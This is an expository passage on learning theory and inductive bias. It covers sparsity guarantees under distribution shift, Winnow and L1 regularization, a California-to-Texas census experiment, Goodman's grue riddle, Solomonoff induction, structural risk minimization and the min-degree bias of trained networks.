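Real labels contain mistakes, and often no allowed rule fits them all. For that case, let *opt* be the lowest error rate that any allowed rule achieves in training, and let λ be the lowest total of training error and test error that any single allowed rule achieves. The learner takes the rule h with the fewest training mistakes. With a sample of order (d + k log n + log(1/δ))/(r²ε²), its test error is at most

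(opt + λ)/r + ε,

with high probability. The features that have to overlap are now those of h and of the rule that achieves λ. If clerical errors affect 3% of labels in both training and testing, and no rule does better than the true one, then opt is 3%, λ is 6%, and the bound is 9% plus ε when the distributions match on A. With a weight ratio of one half it doubles to 18%. A learner cannot compute λ from its training data, because λ depends on the test labels. If the correct labels were reversed in testing while the inputs stayed the same, λ would be 1 and the bound would be empty.

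### Learners with and without the default

Some algorithms find sparse rules quickly in special cases. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) presents one called Winnow. Its basic form learns "or" rules in which k of n binary features matter, such as "answer 1 if feature 12 or feature 307 is present". It receives one input at a time, answers 0 or 1, and then receives feedback on whether the answer was right.

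Winnow gives every feature a weight, starting at 1. It answers 1 if the weights of the features present in the input add up to more than n/2, and it changes weights only after a mistake:

- If it answered 0 and should have answered 1, it doubles the weight of every feature that was present.
- If it answered 1 and should have answered 0, it sets the weight of every feature that was present to zero.

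Littlestone proves that Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes. Each doubling step doubles at least one relevant weight, because the correct answer is 1 only when a relevant feature is present. Relevant weights never drop to zero, because the correct answer is never 0 when a relevant feature is present. No weight exceeds n, because Winnow already answers 1 when a feature with weight above n/2 is present, so that weight is not doubled again. Each of the k relevant weights can therefore double at most log₂ n times, which limits the doubling steps to k log₂ n. Each zeroing step removes more than n/2 from the total weight, which starts at n and grows by at most n/2 in each doubling step, so there can be at most two more zeroing steps than doubling steps.

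Winnow makes at most 55 mistakes when two of 10,000 features are relevant, and at most 81 when two of a million are. Littlestone also shows that no algorithm can improve on this kind of bound by more than a constant factor. The perceptron, an older algorithm that adds to its weights where Winnow multiplies them, does much worse. Littlestone cites experiments in which the perceptron's mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

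The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary picks, so it also holds when the distribution shifts. If the inputs come from one source for a year and then from another, Winnow still makes at most 55 mistakes in total, as long as the same "or" rule is true throughout and Winnow keeps receiving corrections. But the mistakes may come late, since an adversary could repeat one input thousands of times and then switch to inputs that Winnow still misclassifies.

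Winnow's arithmetic shows this default. A feature that was absent from every input so far still has weight 1, and when it first appears it adds 1 to a sum that has to exceed 5,000, so on its own it will almost never change the answer. But Winnow's basic form cannot represent the XOR rule, so it excludes that answer before seeing any data.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, compares two versions of logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability for each label. Both versions add a penalty for large weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. If two features are identical and their weights must sum to 1, the L2 penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when the weight is split equally and 1 when it is all on one feature, so L2 spreads the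 weight. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases. Squaring also makes the penalty on small weights very small, so L2 tends to leave them in place, whereas L1 pushes many weights to exactly zero.

Ng proves that if some rule using only a few of the n features predicts well, L1 logistic regression comes close to it with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of n. L2 logistic regression lacks this property because it is *rotation-invariant*, which means its prediction stays the same if you rotate all the training inputs and the test input in the same way about the origin. Such a learner cannot distinguish the original features from any other set of perpendicular directions. Even when the true rule is "answer 1 if x₁ is at least t", it must find the right direction in n-dimensional space from the examples alone. Ng shows that for any rotation-invariant learner, there is at least one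 problem of this kind, with a single relevant feature and no errors in the labels, that requires a number of examples proportional to n/ε to reach an error rate of ε.

Ng trained both versions on 100 examples in which only one feature mattered, and varied the total number of features up to 1,000. The L1 version's error stayed low throughout, while the L2 version's rose quickly towards 50%, the error rate of random guessing. The L1 version also did clearly better when three features mattered, and when every feature mattered but each one half as much as the one before.

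Ng's list of rotation-invariant learners includes the perceptron, most support vector machines, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from suitably symmetric random starting weights. The result for networks does not cover training with Adam, a standard optimizer for large language models, because Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, which breaks the symmetry. Ng's result also concerns the worst case, so a rotation-invariant learner may do well on other problems.

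Without noise, the disadvantage disappears for ordinary linear regression once there are as many examples as features and the training inputs span every dimension. Although it is rotation-invariant, it can then identify the single relevant feature. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) shows that with noise, rotation-invariant learners still do worse on such problems than simple learners that treat the features separately, even when there are as many examples as features or more.

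These two results concern features that vary during training, where an irrelevant one can match the labels by chance. Neither result is about a shift in distribution. For a feature that never varies, the contrast can disappear. If red is coded as 0 and every training photo has a red pixel, L2 logistic regression also gives the pixel a weight of exactly zero, because any other weight would add to the penalty without improving the fit. A learner can therefore ignore the red pixel without a general preference for sparse rules.

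*Sparsity* can also apply to positions in a text. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in LLMs* studies when a language model can handle sequences longer than those it was trained on. An idealized transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can do this when each token (a word or piece of a word) depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens. A longer sequence then has more positions to ignore but does not require a more complex rule.

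### Census data from California and Texas

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the theorem with data from the 2024 American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau. They trained L1 logistic regression on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. They kept only people in the 30 occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans.

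Each person had 29 features, such as age, education and occupation. Each possible value of a categorical feature became its own column of 1s and 0s, which made 711 columns in all. Of these, 287 came from the ten features in the standard version of the task, and Aaronson and colleagues added the rest as possible distractions. They tried 17 strengths of the L1 penalty, and the number of columns the model used ranged from eight under the strongest penalty to nearly all of them under the weakest. They repeated everything with five random splits of the Californians into training and validation sets.

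The accuracies below are balanced, meaning that they average the success rates for people above and below $50,000:

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.45% | 81.72% |
| 75 | 87.42% | 86.67% |
| 102 | 87.54% | 86.81% |
| 449 | 87.73% | 86.24% |
| 672 | 87.67% | 82.89% |
| 701 | 87.65% | 79.00% |
| 702 | 87.63% | 77.29% |

Accuracy on Texans peaks at 86.8% with about 102 columns and falls to 77.3% with about 702. Accuracy on held-out Californians changes by no more than 0.2 percentage points over the same range, so the fall can't be detected from it. Still, choosing the penalty with the best Californian score would have left about 449 columns and lowered Texan accuracy just over half a point from its peak. Most of the fall occurs at penalties so weak that they hardly restrain the model.

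Aaronson and colleagues also measured how much each column's distribution differed between the states. The largest difference among the columns in use rose at around 100 columns, about where accuracy on Texans began to fall. The theorem requires the features in A to match jointly, but they compared columns one at a time. Nobody knows which features the true rule uses, either, if there is one. They therefore describe the result as an association between sparsity and accuracy on the new state, not as a check of the theorem's condition.

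The last two rows of the table are another reason for caution. Between them, the model gains about one column, but its accuracy on Texans drops by 1.7 points. The extra column is very unlikely to explain that drop. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, and a large weight on a column that behaves differently in Texas does more harm than a small one.

Some of the columns look especially likely to transfer badly. The pool included the features of a commuting task, and *Retiring Adult* (2021), which introduced these prediction tasks, lists a state code and local area codes among them. With the coding described above, a "lives in California" column would be 1 for everyone in training and 0 for everyone in testing, much like the red pixel. Columns for Californian districts would be 0 for every Texan. Most analysts would remove such columns before applying a model to another state. The experiment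 has no run without them, so it's hard to tell how much of the fall comes from a general benefit of sparsity and how much from location codes that could never have transferred.

### When dropping a feature costs accuracy

The Texan results also show that a model can ignore too much. With only eight columns, the model scored 81.7%, about five points below its best. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines why linear models often hold up in new settings even though the world is not linear. It includes a simple calculation that helps explain when a restriction is useful.

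They suppose that the inputs have the same distribution in the old and new settings, and that the best prediction is the sum of a linear part that is the same in both settings and a nonlinear part that may change. A flexible model learns both parts from the old setting, while a restricted model learns only the linear part. In the simplest case, the nonlinear part in the new setting is c times what it was in the old one. If its average square in the old setting was S, the restricted model's avoidable squared error in the new setting is c²S, because its predictions leave that part out. The flexible model's is (1 − c)²S, because its predictions include that part at its old size.

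The restricted model therefore has the lower error exactly when c is below one half. At c = 0.3, the errors are 0.09S for the restricted model and 0.49S for the flexible one. At c = 0.8, they are 0.64S and 0.04S. The same algebra applies if the first part is what the learner can predict from the features it keeps and the second is what the dropped features add. Dropping a feature therefore helps only if the feature loses more than half of its predictive effect in the new setting.

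This comparison assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, the flexible model also has to estimate the second part, which can favor the restricted model further. Lin and colleagues state that linear models have no general advantage, since a straight-line relationship can break down in a new setting just as a complicated one can. The advantage depends on whether the restriction removes the part that changes, and c cannot be determined from the old setting's data alone.

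Inputs from the new setting may not reveal which features to use. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) tests a method that selects features based on unlabelled inputs from that setting. One set of simulations compares predicting an outcome from a feature C₂ alone with predicting it from C₂ and another feature, X. Including X gives better predictions when the new setting changes C₁, a third variable that neither predictor uses, but worse predictions when there is a large change in X itself.

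By design, both changes in the simulations leave the observed inputs with the same distribution. The method therefore cannot distinguish the changes from those inputs, and it selects each option equally often under either change. Its error falls between those of always keeping X and always dropping it. Labels from the new setting could separate the two cases, because X still helps predict the outcome in one and makes predictions worse in the other.

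## Simplicity depends on how the inputs are described

A learner can prefer the rule with the fewest features only after someone has decided what the features are. Several lists of features can usually describe the same inputs equally fully, and a rule that uses one feature from one list may use two from another. Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds depends on this freedom to choose the features.

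### Grue and bleen

Goodman gave the riddle its best-known form in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Fix a future date T, say 1 January 2030, and define two new colour words:

- An object is *grue* if someone observes it before T and it is green, or if nobody observes it before T and it is blue.
- An object is *bleen* if someone observes it before T and it is blue, or if nobody observes it before T and it is green.

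No stone changes colour under these definitions. An emerald dug up in 2020 is grue if it is green, and an emerald dug up in 2031 is grue only if it is blue. (Aaronson and colleagues use a variant in which the objects themselves switch colour on the date, which leaves the puzzle much the same.)

Every emerald observed so far is green, and because it was observed before T, it is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalizations imply different colors for the first emerald found after T. The date plays the same role as the red pixel in the photos of cats and dogs.

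Hume had asked what justifies any expectation at all. Goodman instead took it for granted that some generalizations gain support from their instances and others do not, and asked what distinguishes them. Seeing one piece of copper conduct electricity is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct it, but learning that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect the next man in the room to be one. Goodman called predicates like "green", which support such predictions, *projectible*, and he wanted to know why "grue" is not.

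The obvious reply is that "grue" is a contrived word with a date hidden in it. But suppose some people grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. They would have to define our words like this:

- An object is green if it is grue and someone observes it before T, or if it is bleen and nobody does.
- An object is blue if it is bleen and someone observes it before T, or if it is grue and nobody does.

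These definitions mirror ours. To those speakers, "all emeralds are green" is the strange claim that emeralds found after T will be bleen, although every earlier one was grue. Calling "grue" complicated because of its definition assumes that "green" is the basic word.

### The same stones under two descriptions

Aaronson and colleagues restate the riddle as a learning problem with two features, the time and the kind of stone. Let e be 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire, and let b be 0 if someone finds the stone before T and 1 if not. The task is to output 1 for green and 0 for blue. The green rule outputs e, which uses one feature, while the grue rule outputs e ⊕ b, which uses both. A learner that is biased toward fewer features therefore predicts that emeralds found from T onward will be green.

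Each stone can also be described by b and a new feature, g = e ⊕ b, which is 1 for emeralds found before T and for sapphires found after it. This description loses no information, because the kind of stone is g ⊕ b.

| Stone | Found | e | b | g | Green rule | Grue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald | before T | 1 | 0 | 1 | green | green |
| Sapphire | before T | 0 | 0 | 0 | blue | blue |
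| Emerald | after T | 1 | 1 | 0 | green | blue |
| Sapphire | after T | 0 | 1 | 1 | blue | green |

In this description the grue rule is g, and the green rule is g ⊕ b. The grue rule now uses fewer inputs, so the same learner with the same preference predicts blue emeralds after T. Redefining the answers has the same effect. If the learner has to answer "grue" or "bleen" instead of "green" or "blue", the grue rule uses e alone, and the green rule also needs the date.

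The sparsity theorem is true under both descriptions, but its assumption changes. With k = 1, it assumes that the true rule uses a single feature. If emeralds stay green, that assumption is true for the features e and b but false for g and b, and the proof gives no reason to choose one description over the other.

### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none, so we should prefer generalizations that use "green". This breaks the symmetry between the two words, but only by appealing to the history of a language. A community that had always predicted with "grue" would have an equally good record up to T, and by the same standard it would be right to expect blue emeralds after T. Goodman accepted this because he wanted to describe good inductive practice and had given up on proving that it will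 succeed.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that entrenchment has problems even as a description. It is unclear how to count past successes, since a kitchen experiment repeated a thousand times a day should presumably not outweigh one CERN result that took twenty years to prepare. Entrenchment also favors an old theory that survives by piling up exceptions over a simple new theory, whereas scientists adopt the new one.

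W. V. Quine looked instead for a difference between "green" and "grue" in nature. Two green emeralds are more similar than a green one and a blue one, even if the second pair are both grue, and Quine held that projectible words pick out *natural kinds* of similar things. People are born with a sense of similarity, and he suggested that natural selection had tuned it, because creatures that grouped things badly would have predicted badly. But a creature that expected grue emeralds would have made the same predictions up to now as one that expected green ones. Selection before T could favour the creature that expected green emeralds only if the other had some other disadvantage, such as needing a larger brain to keep track of the date.

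Physics also relies on kinds that nobody is born recognizing. Scorzato doubts that anyone can say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that it appears in our best theories. That explanation is circular, since we were supposed to use natural kinds to decide which theories to project. Natural kinds also don't rule out bad theories, because a crude law with a long list of exceptions may mention only natural kinds.

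### What an instrument can measure

In 1990, Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical test for natural properties. In a *conceptual space*, the dimensions are qualities such as hue, and each object is a point. A natural property occupies a convex region, so every point on a straight line between two members is also a member. Suppose we plot each stone's hue against the date someone first observes it. Green is a straight band across all dates, so it is convex. Grue is not convex, because it follows the green band up to T and the blue band afterwards. A line from a green stone first observed just before T to a blue stone first observed a century later passes through points shortly after T that are still green and therefore not grue.

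On its own, this test doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which qualities the chart uses. Someone who drew the chart with grueness in place of hue would find that grue is convex and green is not. Scorzato tries to solve this by appealing to what instruments can measure directly, since we have much less freedom over that than over which words to treat as basic. On this account, every scientific model has to list the quantities it assumes to be directly measurable, and a single direct measurement has to give a central value with a convex range of error around it. For example, a thermometer may read 20 ± 1 °C, but a single reading is never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

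A colorimeter and a clock used on a newly found emerald very close to T might show that it is green, within a small error, and that the time is T, give or take a second. In terms of hue and time, this result is one small box. In terms of grue and bleen, it is two separate patches, because the stone is grue if the true time was just before T and bleen if just after. A device could report a single patch covering both, but that patch would include combinations that the original measurements had ruled out. A smaller patch would overstate the precision. A detector that sensed grueness directly, as accurately as we sense colour, would require new laws of physics and at least one new measurable quantity, which would make the grue theory longer. Also, long after T, nobody can tell whether a green emerald is grue or bleen unless someone recorded when it was first seen.

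Scorzato uses the same requirement against a more general trick. Anyone can define a quantity Ξ so that a whole theory becomes the single equation Ξ = 0, so every theory seems to make just one assumption. This rewriting fails because nobody can measure Ξ directly with an ordinary range of error. Scorzato therefore defines the *epistemic complexity* of a theory as the length of its assumptions in the shortest formulation that keeps its logical content and the precision of all its measurements. Scientists keep the less complex of two equally accurate theories.

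This reply does better than the earlier ones, since changing the vocabulary does not remove the asymmetry. But current physics is the reason for thinking that nobody could build a grue detector, and we trust current physics to hold after T only because we project it. Scorzato accepts this, and aims only to identify what scientists assume, not to show that the assumptions will keep working.

The reply is also hard to apply to machine learning. A camera measures brightness at each pixel, so neither "cat" nor "cat, swapped if the corner pixel is not red" is a direct measurement. A column in a dataset could hold g as easily as e, and nobody can tell from the zeros and ones alone which of the two came from an instrument.

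Aaronson and colleagues assume what the other replies try to establish, that the world reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels. They apply Occam's razor only after making this assumption. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for an animal or a robot with fixed senses. But they give no test for which features are distinguished, and they acknowledge that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary in some data.

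### Rules that depend on a few directions

Suppose a rule labels a photo "day" if its average brightness is above some threshold. It uses every pixel, so it is as far from sparse as a rule can be, but only one number matters. To cover such cases, Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorem to *subspace juntas*. (In computer science, a junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs.) A rule f on n real-valued features is a k-subspace junta if

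f(x) = g(Wx),

where W is a matrix with k rows and n columns, and g takes k numbers and returns 0 or 1. Each row of W is a direction in the input space, and Wx lists k weighted sums of the features. For the "day" rule, k = 1 and every weight is 1/n. A k-sparse rule is the special case in which each row picks out a single feature. If someone rotates the axes, the rows of W rotate with them and their number stays the same, so this measure of simplicity does not depend on the choice of axes.

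The guarantee has the same form as before. Let the true rule be g\*(W\*x) and the learned rule g(Wx), and let A be the space spanned by the rows of both matrices, which has at most 2k dimensions. Let D be the VC dimension of the set of juntas that the learner allows. If the learner draws

m ≥ C · (D/ε) · log(1/(δε))

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every allowed junta that fits them all has a test error of at most ε. This holds for every test distribution whose projection onto A matches the training distribution's. In all directions perpendicular to A, the inputs can change in any way.

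The price is in D. Suppose g combines t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ, and let N be the number of ways to choose ℓ things from k + ℓ. Then Aaronson and colleagues show that

D ≤ 2(kn + tN) · log₂(12t(ℓ + 1)).

With 10,000 features, the bound is about 207,000 for rules that apply one quadratic inequality to two directions. The earlier bound for sparse rules, which apply one quadratic inequality to two of the features, is about 210. Doubling the number of features adds about 14 to the sparse bound but doubles the other one. A better proof could not remove this linear growth, because even rules that only check the sign of one weighted sum of n features have VC dimension n. The learner has to find directions in n-dimensional space instead of choosing two features from a list. Ng's lower bound for rotation-invariant learners also grows linearly with the number of features.

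Limiting the number of directions is also not enough. Let g be a square wave that returns 1 if the whole-number part of its input is odd and 0 if it is even. A set containing only this g has VC dimension 0. But the set of rules g(w · x), where w can be any unit vector, has infinite VC dimension when there are at least two features.

To see why, suppose m points lie along the first axis at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^m. For any labels y₁, …, y_m, let the first coordinate of w be the binary fraction 0.y₁y₂…y_m. Multiplying by 2^i moves the binary point i places to the right, so the whole-number part of w · x_i ends in y_i in binary and is odd exactly when y_i is 1. For the labels 1, 0, 1, the fraction is 0.101, or 0.625. The products are 1.25, 2.5 and 5, with whole-number parts 1, 2 and 5, which are odd, even and odd. The same wave can therefore produce any labelling of any number of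 these points if w is chosen to match, so no sample size gives a guarantee. The polynomial condition excludes the square wave but admits classifiers built from many common kinds of neural network.

Subspace juntas do not solve Goodman's riddle. When features take only the values 0 and 1, e ⊕ b is 1 exactly when e + b = 1. The grue rule therefore depends on one direction, e + b, and the green rule also depends on one direction, e, so counting directions gives a tie. The same is true of the XOR rule for photos. A learner could still choose between the green and grue rules because green needs one threshold and grue needs two, but it would need a further preference.

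If time is a continuous number instead, the grue rule does need two directions. But replacing e with g still reverses the count, because the replacement flips the stone feature at T, which no rotation of the axes does.

### Short programs

Perhaps simplicity should apply to a rule's whole description. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a method in 1964, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines it in detail. The learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. It considers every program that a universal computer can run and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), so a 100-bit program starts with about a million times the weight of a 120-bit one. As data arrive, programs lose weight in proportion to how badly they predicted, and the remaining weights determine the next prediction.

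The usual measure of error here is log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that occurred has a loss of log₂(1/p), which is 0 bits for p = 1, 1 bit for p = 1/2 and about 20 bits for p = one in a million. If an L-bit program predicts the sequence well, the total loss of Solomonoff's method is at most L bits higher than the program's, however long the sequence is. This is because the method's probability for any sequence is a weighted sum of the probabilities that programs give it, so it is at least 2^(−L) times the probability that this program gives.

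No computer can carry out the method. Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence. A predictor that learns every computable pattern therefore cannot be computable.

In an ordinary programming language, a program that always outputs "green" for emeralds is shorter than one that stores T and switches to "blue". In a language with "grue" and "bleen" built in, the always-green program is the longer one. Defenders of the method cite the *invariance theorem*. A universal language can run another language's programs through a translator, so the lengths of the shortest programs for a sequence in two such languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence.

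Sterkenburg replies that the order of choices matters. If we fix two languages first, the difference per symbol approaches zero as the sequence grows, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose languages that make the difference as large as we like.

Goodman's question is of the second kind, since it concerns one prediction after a fixed body of evidence. Suppose the grue program is 20 bits shorter than the green one in the learner's language. The learner then favours grue by about a million to one until T. If the next emerald is green, it refutes the grue program and the learner incurs a loss of about 20 bits, but predicts well from then on. The total loss stays within the guarantee, even though the learner was confidently wrong about the first emerald after T, which is the prediction Goodman asked about.

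### Justifying a bias by its record

Rules that are simple in our usual vocabulary have worked very often, but that record does not by itself justify preferring them. Ebtekar and colleagues showed by counting that solved problems alone give no reason to favour any solution to the next one. With two binary features and two labels, there are 16 possible rules, and after a thousand solved problems all 16 are still equally supported for the next one.

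The grue problem also applies to policies for choosing rules. The policy "prefer rules with few features" and the policy "prefer rules with few features until 2030 and rules with many afterwards" have been equally successful so far. To choose between them, the learner has to assume that the next problem resembles the earlier ones in the relevant way, which is another bias.

### Simplicity relative to what the learner has

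In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues proposed measuring how *accessible* a predictor is to a particular learner, instead of its absolute simplicity. They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest message that identifies the predictor to that learner. To give someone the text of *Hamlet*, for example, you could send the whole play, a compressed file, a one-line download command or, if the recipient knows the play, just its title. The length of the shortest message depends on what the recipient already has, which they call an *information vantage point*.

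They formalize this by letting Solomonoff's universal computer read from a store of data q, which holds everything available to the learner beforehand, such as a snapshot of the web. A program of length L still gets weight 2^(−L), but a program that uses a physics textbook or a Python interpreter from q only needs to include its address. The choice of language then matters less, because a short program can load any language already in q.

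Their main theorem compares this method with any other predictor, whose code is p, on any data x:

loss of the method − loss of p ≤ I(p : x | q) + a constant.

Here I(p : x | q) is the number of bits by which p shortens the description of x for someone who already has q, and the constant depends only on the underlying computer. Suppose x records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. A predictor with the results written into its code has zero loss and beats the method by about 1,000 bits, but it contains 1,000 bits about x that were not in q. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information, even with random numbers, so any predictor that does much better than the method must have had some of the answers in advance.

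This gives them a reason to prefer the line f(x) = x to the cubic in their example with the numbers from 0 to 18. A short program can select the line after receiving only f(4) = 4. A program that selected that particular cubic before receiving all three observations would have to contain information equivalent to the missing ones.

The answer avoids the regress because it does not rest on past success. A learner favours accessible predictors because it cannot use the others. But accessibility admittedly depends on q, so it does not favour green for everyone. The green rule is short if q holds our dictionaries and textbooks, but a library written by speakers of "grue" would make the grue rule short instead. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the method may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

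Even that claim is weak when T arrives. Both rules can be written in either library, perhaps a few dozen bits apart. The theorem limits only the total loss, so a difference of 20 bits still allows one disastrous prediction.

### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg wrote before Ebtekar and colleagues and was criticizing Solomonoff's original method, but some of the criticisms apply beyond it. One is that the method learns every computable pattern because it gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight, not because it prefers short programs. Any other computable choice of positive weights that add up to no more than 1 yields a predictor in the same family with the same property. Sterkenburg concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation of why the method is reliable.

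Ebtekar and colleagues partially answer this. Their theorem also depends on giving every program some weight, but the size of the weight limits how much the learner can lose. The learner loses at most 20 bits with a weight of 2^(−20) but may lose 1,000 with a weight of 2^(−1000), so it makes sense to give the larger weights to feasible predictors. This justifies a preference among predictors without assuming that the world is simple.

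Sterkenburg's other main criticism is harder to answer. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so its defenders treat it as a standard that real systems approximate. But any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer. Calling a system an approximation therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone chooses the computer on independent grounds. The version with a vantage point also needs independent grounds for choosing q.

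Sterkenburg does not reject Occam's razor altogether. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defends a narrower form of it, based on a method called structural risk minimization. The learner arranges its hypotheses in advance into a series of sets H₁, H₂ and so on, each with a finite VC dimension and a weight w. It then chooses the hypothesis with the lowest total of training error and penalty, where the penalty is a constant times

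√( (VC dimension of the set + log(1/w) + log(1/δ)) / m ).

If two hypothesis sets have VC dimensions of 3 and 10 and equal weights, then with 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, their penalties are about 8.2% and 11.7%. A hypothesis from the larger set is chosen only if its training error is more than 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the best hypothesis from the smaller set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis has a true error no higher than its training error plus its penalty.

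Sterkenburg argues that a learner with a very rich set of hypotheses needs some trade-off of this kind to get such a guarantee, whether or not the truth is simple. The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity only stand in for background facts about a subject. Sterkenburg thinks Norton overlooks that preferring simple hypotheses can be a good strategy even when the process behind the data is complex.

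VC dimension depends less on how the inputs are described than program length or the number of parameters does, because renaming the inputs does not change how many ways a set of rules can label them. It can also differ greatly from the number of parameters, as with the rules based on sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension.

This robustness does not help with the emeralds. The set of rules that use only e and the set that use only g both have VC dimension 2, so a learner gets the same penalties and equally good guarantees whichever set it puts first in its series. Sterkenburg states explicitly that the theory cannot determine which series to choose. The guarantee also covers only new inputs from the training distribution, so if every training stone was found before T, it is compatible with both rules. In the paper on Solomonoff, Sterkenburg recommends giving up the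 search for a universal standard and asking instead what bias a given learning method has and for what kinds of data that bias is appropriate.

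## What trained networks do on inputs they never saw

Researchers can find out what bias a neural network has by training it, giving it inputs unlike any in its training set and recording its outputs. Those outputs can be entirely predictable and still be wrong. In most of the experiments below, the researchers chose the true rule themselves, so an output is correct if it agrees with that rule.

### Withholding part of the input space

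In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) withhold a whole region of the input space from training. The network trains on every input outside the region and learns to label them all correctly, so its errors inside the region can't be due to a small sample. Its outputs there depend only on its inductive bias.

Their features take the values +1 and −1. With this coding, multiplying two features gives their XOR, since the product is −1 exactly when the features differ. Every function of such features has exactly one expression as a sum of products of features, each with its own coefficient. For three voters who each vote +1 or −1, the majority is

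(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The *degree* of a function is the number of features in the longest product in this sum, so the majority function has degree 3.

The *min-degree interpolator* is the consistent hypothesis with the least weight on long products. The comparison between two consistent hypotheses starts with the longest products that appear in either. The hypothesis with the smaller sum of squared coefficients on those products ranks higher. If the sums are equal, the comparison moves to products with one feature fewer, and so on. Exactly one hypothesis ranks first, because if two tied, their average would also fit the data and would rank above both.

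For the red-pixel photos, with red coded as +1, the min-degree interpolator is the animal rule x, which has degree 1, while the XOR rule xy has degree 2. The two emerald rules tied when we counted directions, but they differ in degree, since the green rule e has degree 1 and the grue rule eb has degree 2. But degree, like sparsity, favours the grue rule if the network receives g in place of e.

### Two examples with wrong answers

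Suppose the true rule is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, and x₁ is +1 in every training example. Then x₂ + x₃x₄ also fits the training data, and it is the min-degree interpolator. The function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ fits too and has the same degree, but it has two degree-2 terms instead of one.

On the withheld inputs, where x₁ is −1, the true rule gives −(x₂ + x₃x₄), the negative of what the network has learned. If x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all +1, the network outputs 2 and the correct answer is −2. The two functions agree only when x₂ and x₃x₄ cancel and both give 0. A preference for fewer features would lead to the same mistake, since the learned function drops x₁. The sparsity theorem gives no guarantee here, because the true rule uses a feature whose distribution has changed.

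The second example is the majority of three voters, when voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2,

which has degree 2. If both of those voters vote −1, it reduces to −1 + 2x₃.

| Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Seen in training | Majority | Min-degree output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both +1 | either | yes | +1 | +1 |
| one +1, one −1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
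| one +1, one −1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| both −1 | +1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| both −1 | −1 | no | −1 | −3 |

If the sign of the output determines the winner, the min-degree rule gives the wrong winner when voter 3 votes +1. The sign is +1 if voters 1 and 2 both vote +1, and otherwise it matches voter 3's vote.

Ignoring irrelevant features doesn't help choose between the majority rule and its rival in this example. In the training data, each voter's choice sometimes changes the result while the other two votes stay the same, so every consistent hypothesis must use all three votes. Both rules are 3-sparse, so only some other measure of simplicity can separate them.

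### Which networks learn the min-degree interpolator

Abbe and colleagues prove that three kinds of network tend to use products of fewer input features when these fit the training data. The most general proof concerns *random features models*, in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the weights that combine its outputs. With d input features, a typical random unit contains a product of k features with a squared coefficient of order d^(−k), so the combining weights need a total squared size of order d^k to build up that product. With a thousand input features, a product of two needs a total roughly a thousand times as large as a single feature does. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution that fits the training data with the smallest total, so it uses shorter products wherever they fit.

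The theorem holds in the limit of very many random units and input features, if the true rule depends on a bounded number of features. It also requires a condition on the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies. The popular ReLU function, max(0, z), does not meet it. In one experiment, the true rule was x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆, and x₁ was fixed at +1 during training. The ReLU model replaced the first product with x₂x₃, as expected, but gave equal weights to x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆, so these two terms cancel when x₁ is −1.

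The other two proofs cover diagonal linear networks, which process each feature separately, and fully connected linear networks with two layers. Both assume a linear rule, very small initial weights, and training data in which one feature is always +1. That feature is indistinguishable from a constant during training, and the constant term in the last layer changes fastest, so it absorbs the feature's contribution. If the feature's true coefficient is 3, the output is too high by 6 on withheld inputs, where the feature is −1.

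For Transformers, the evidence is mostly experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained them on three rules with 15 binary features and repeated each experiment ten times. In all three cases, the learned function was close to the min-degree interpolator. For the XOR of two features with the input (−1, −1) withheld, the min-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 on the withheld input instead of the correct +1.

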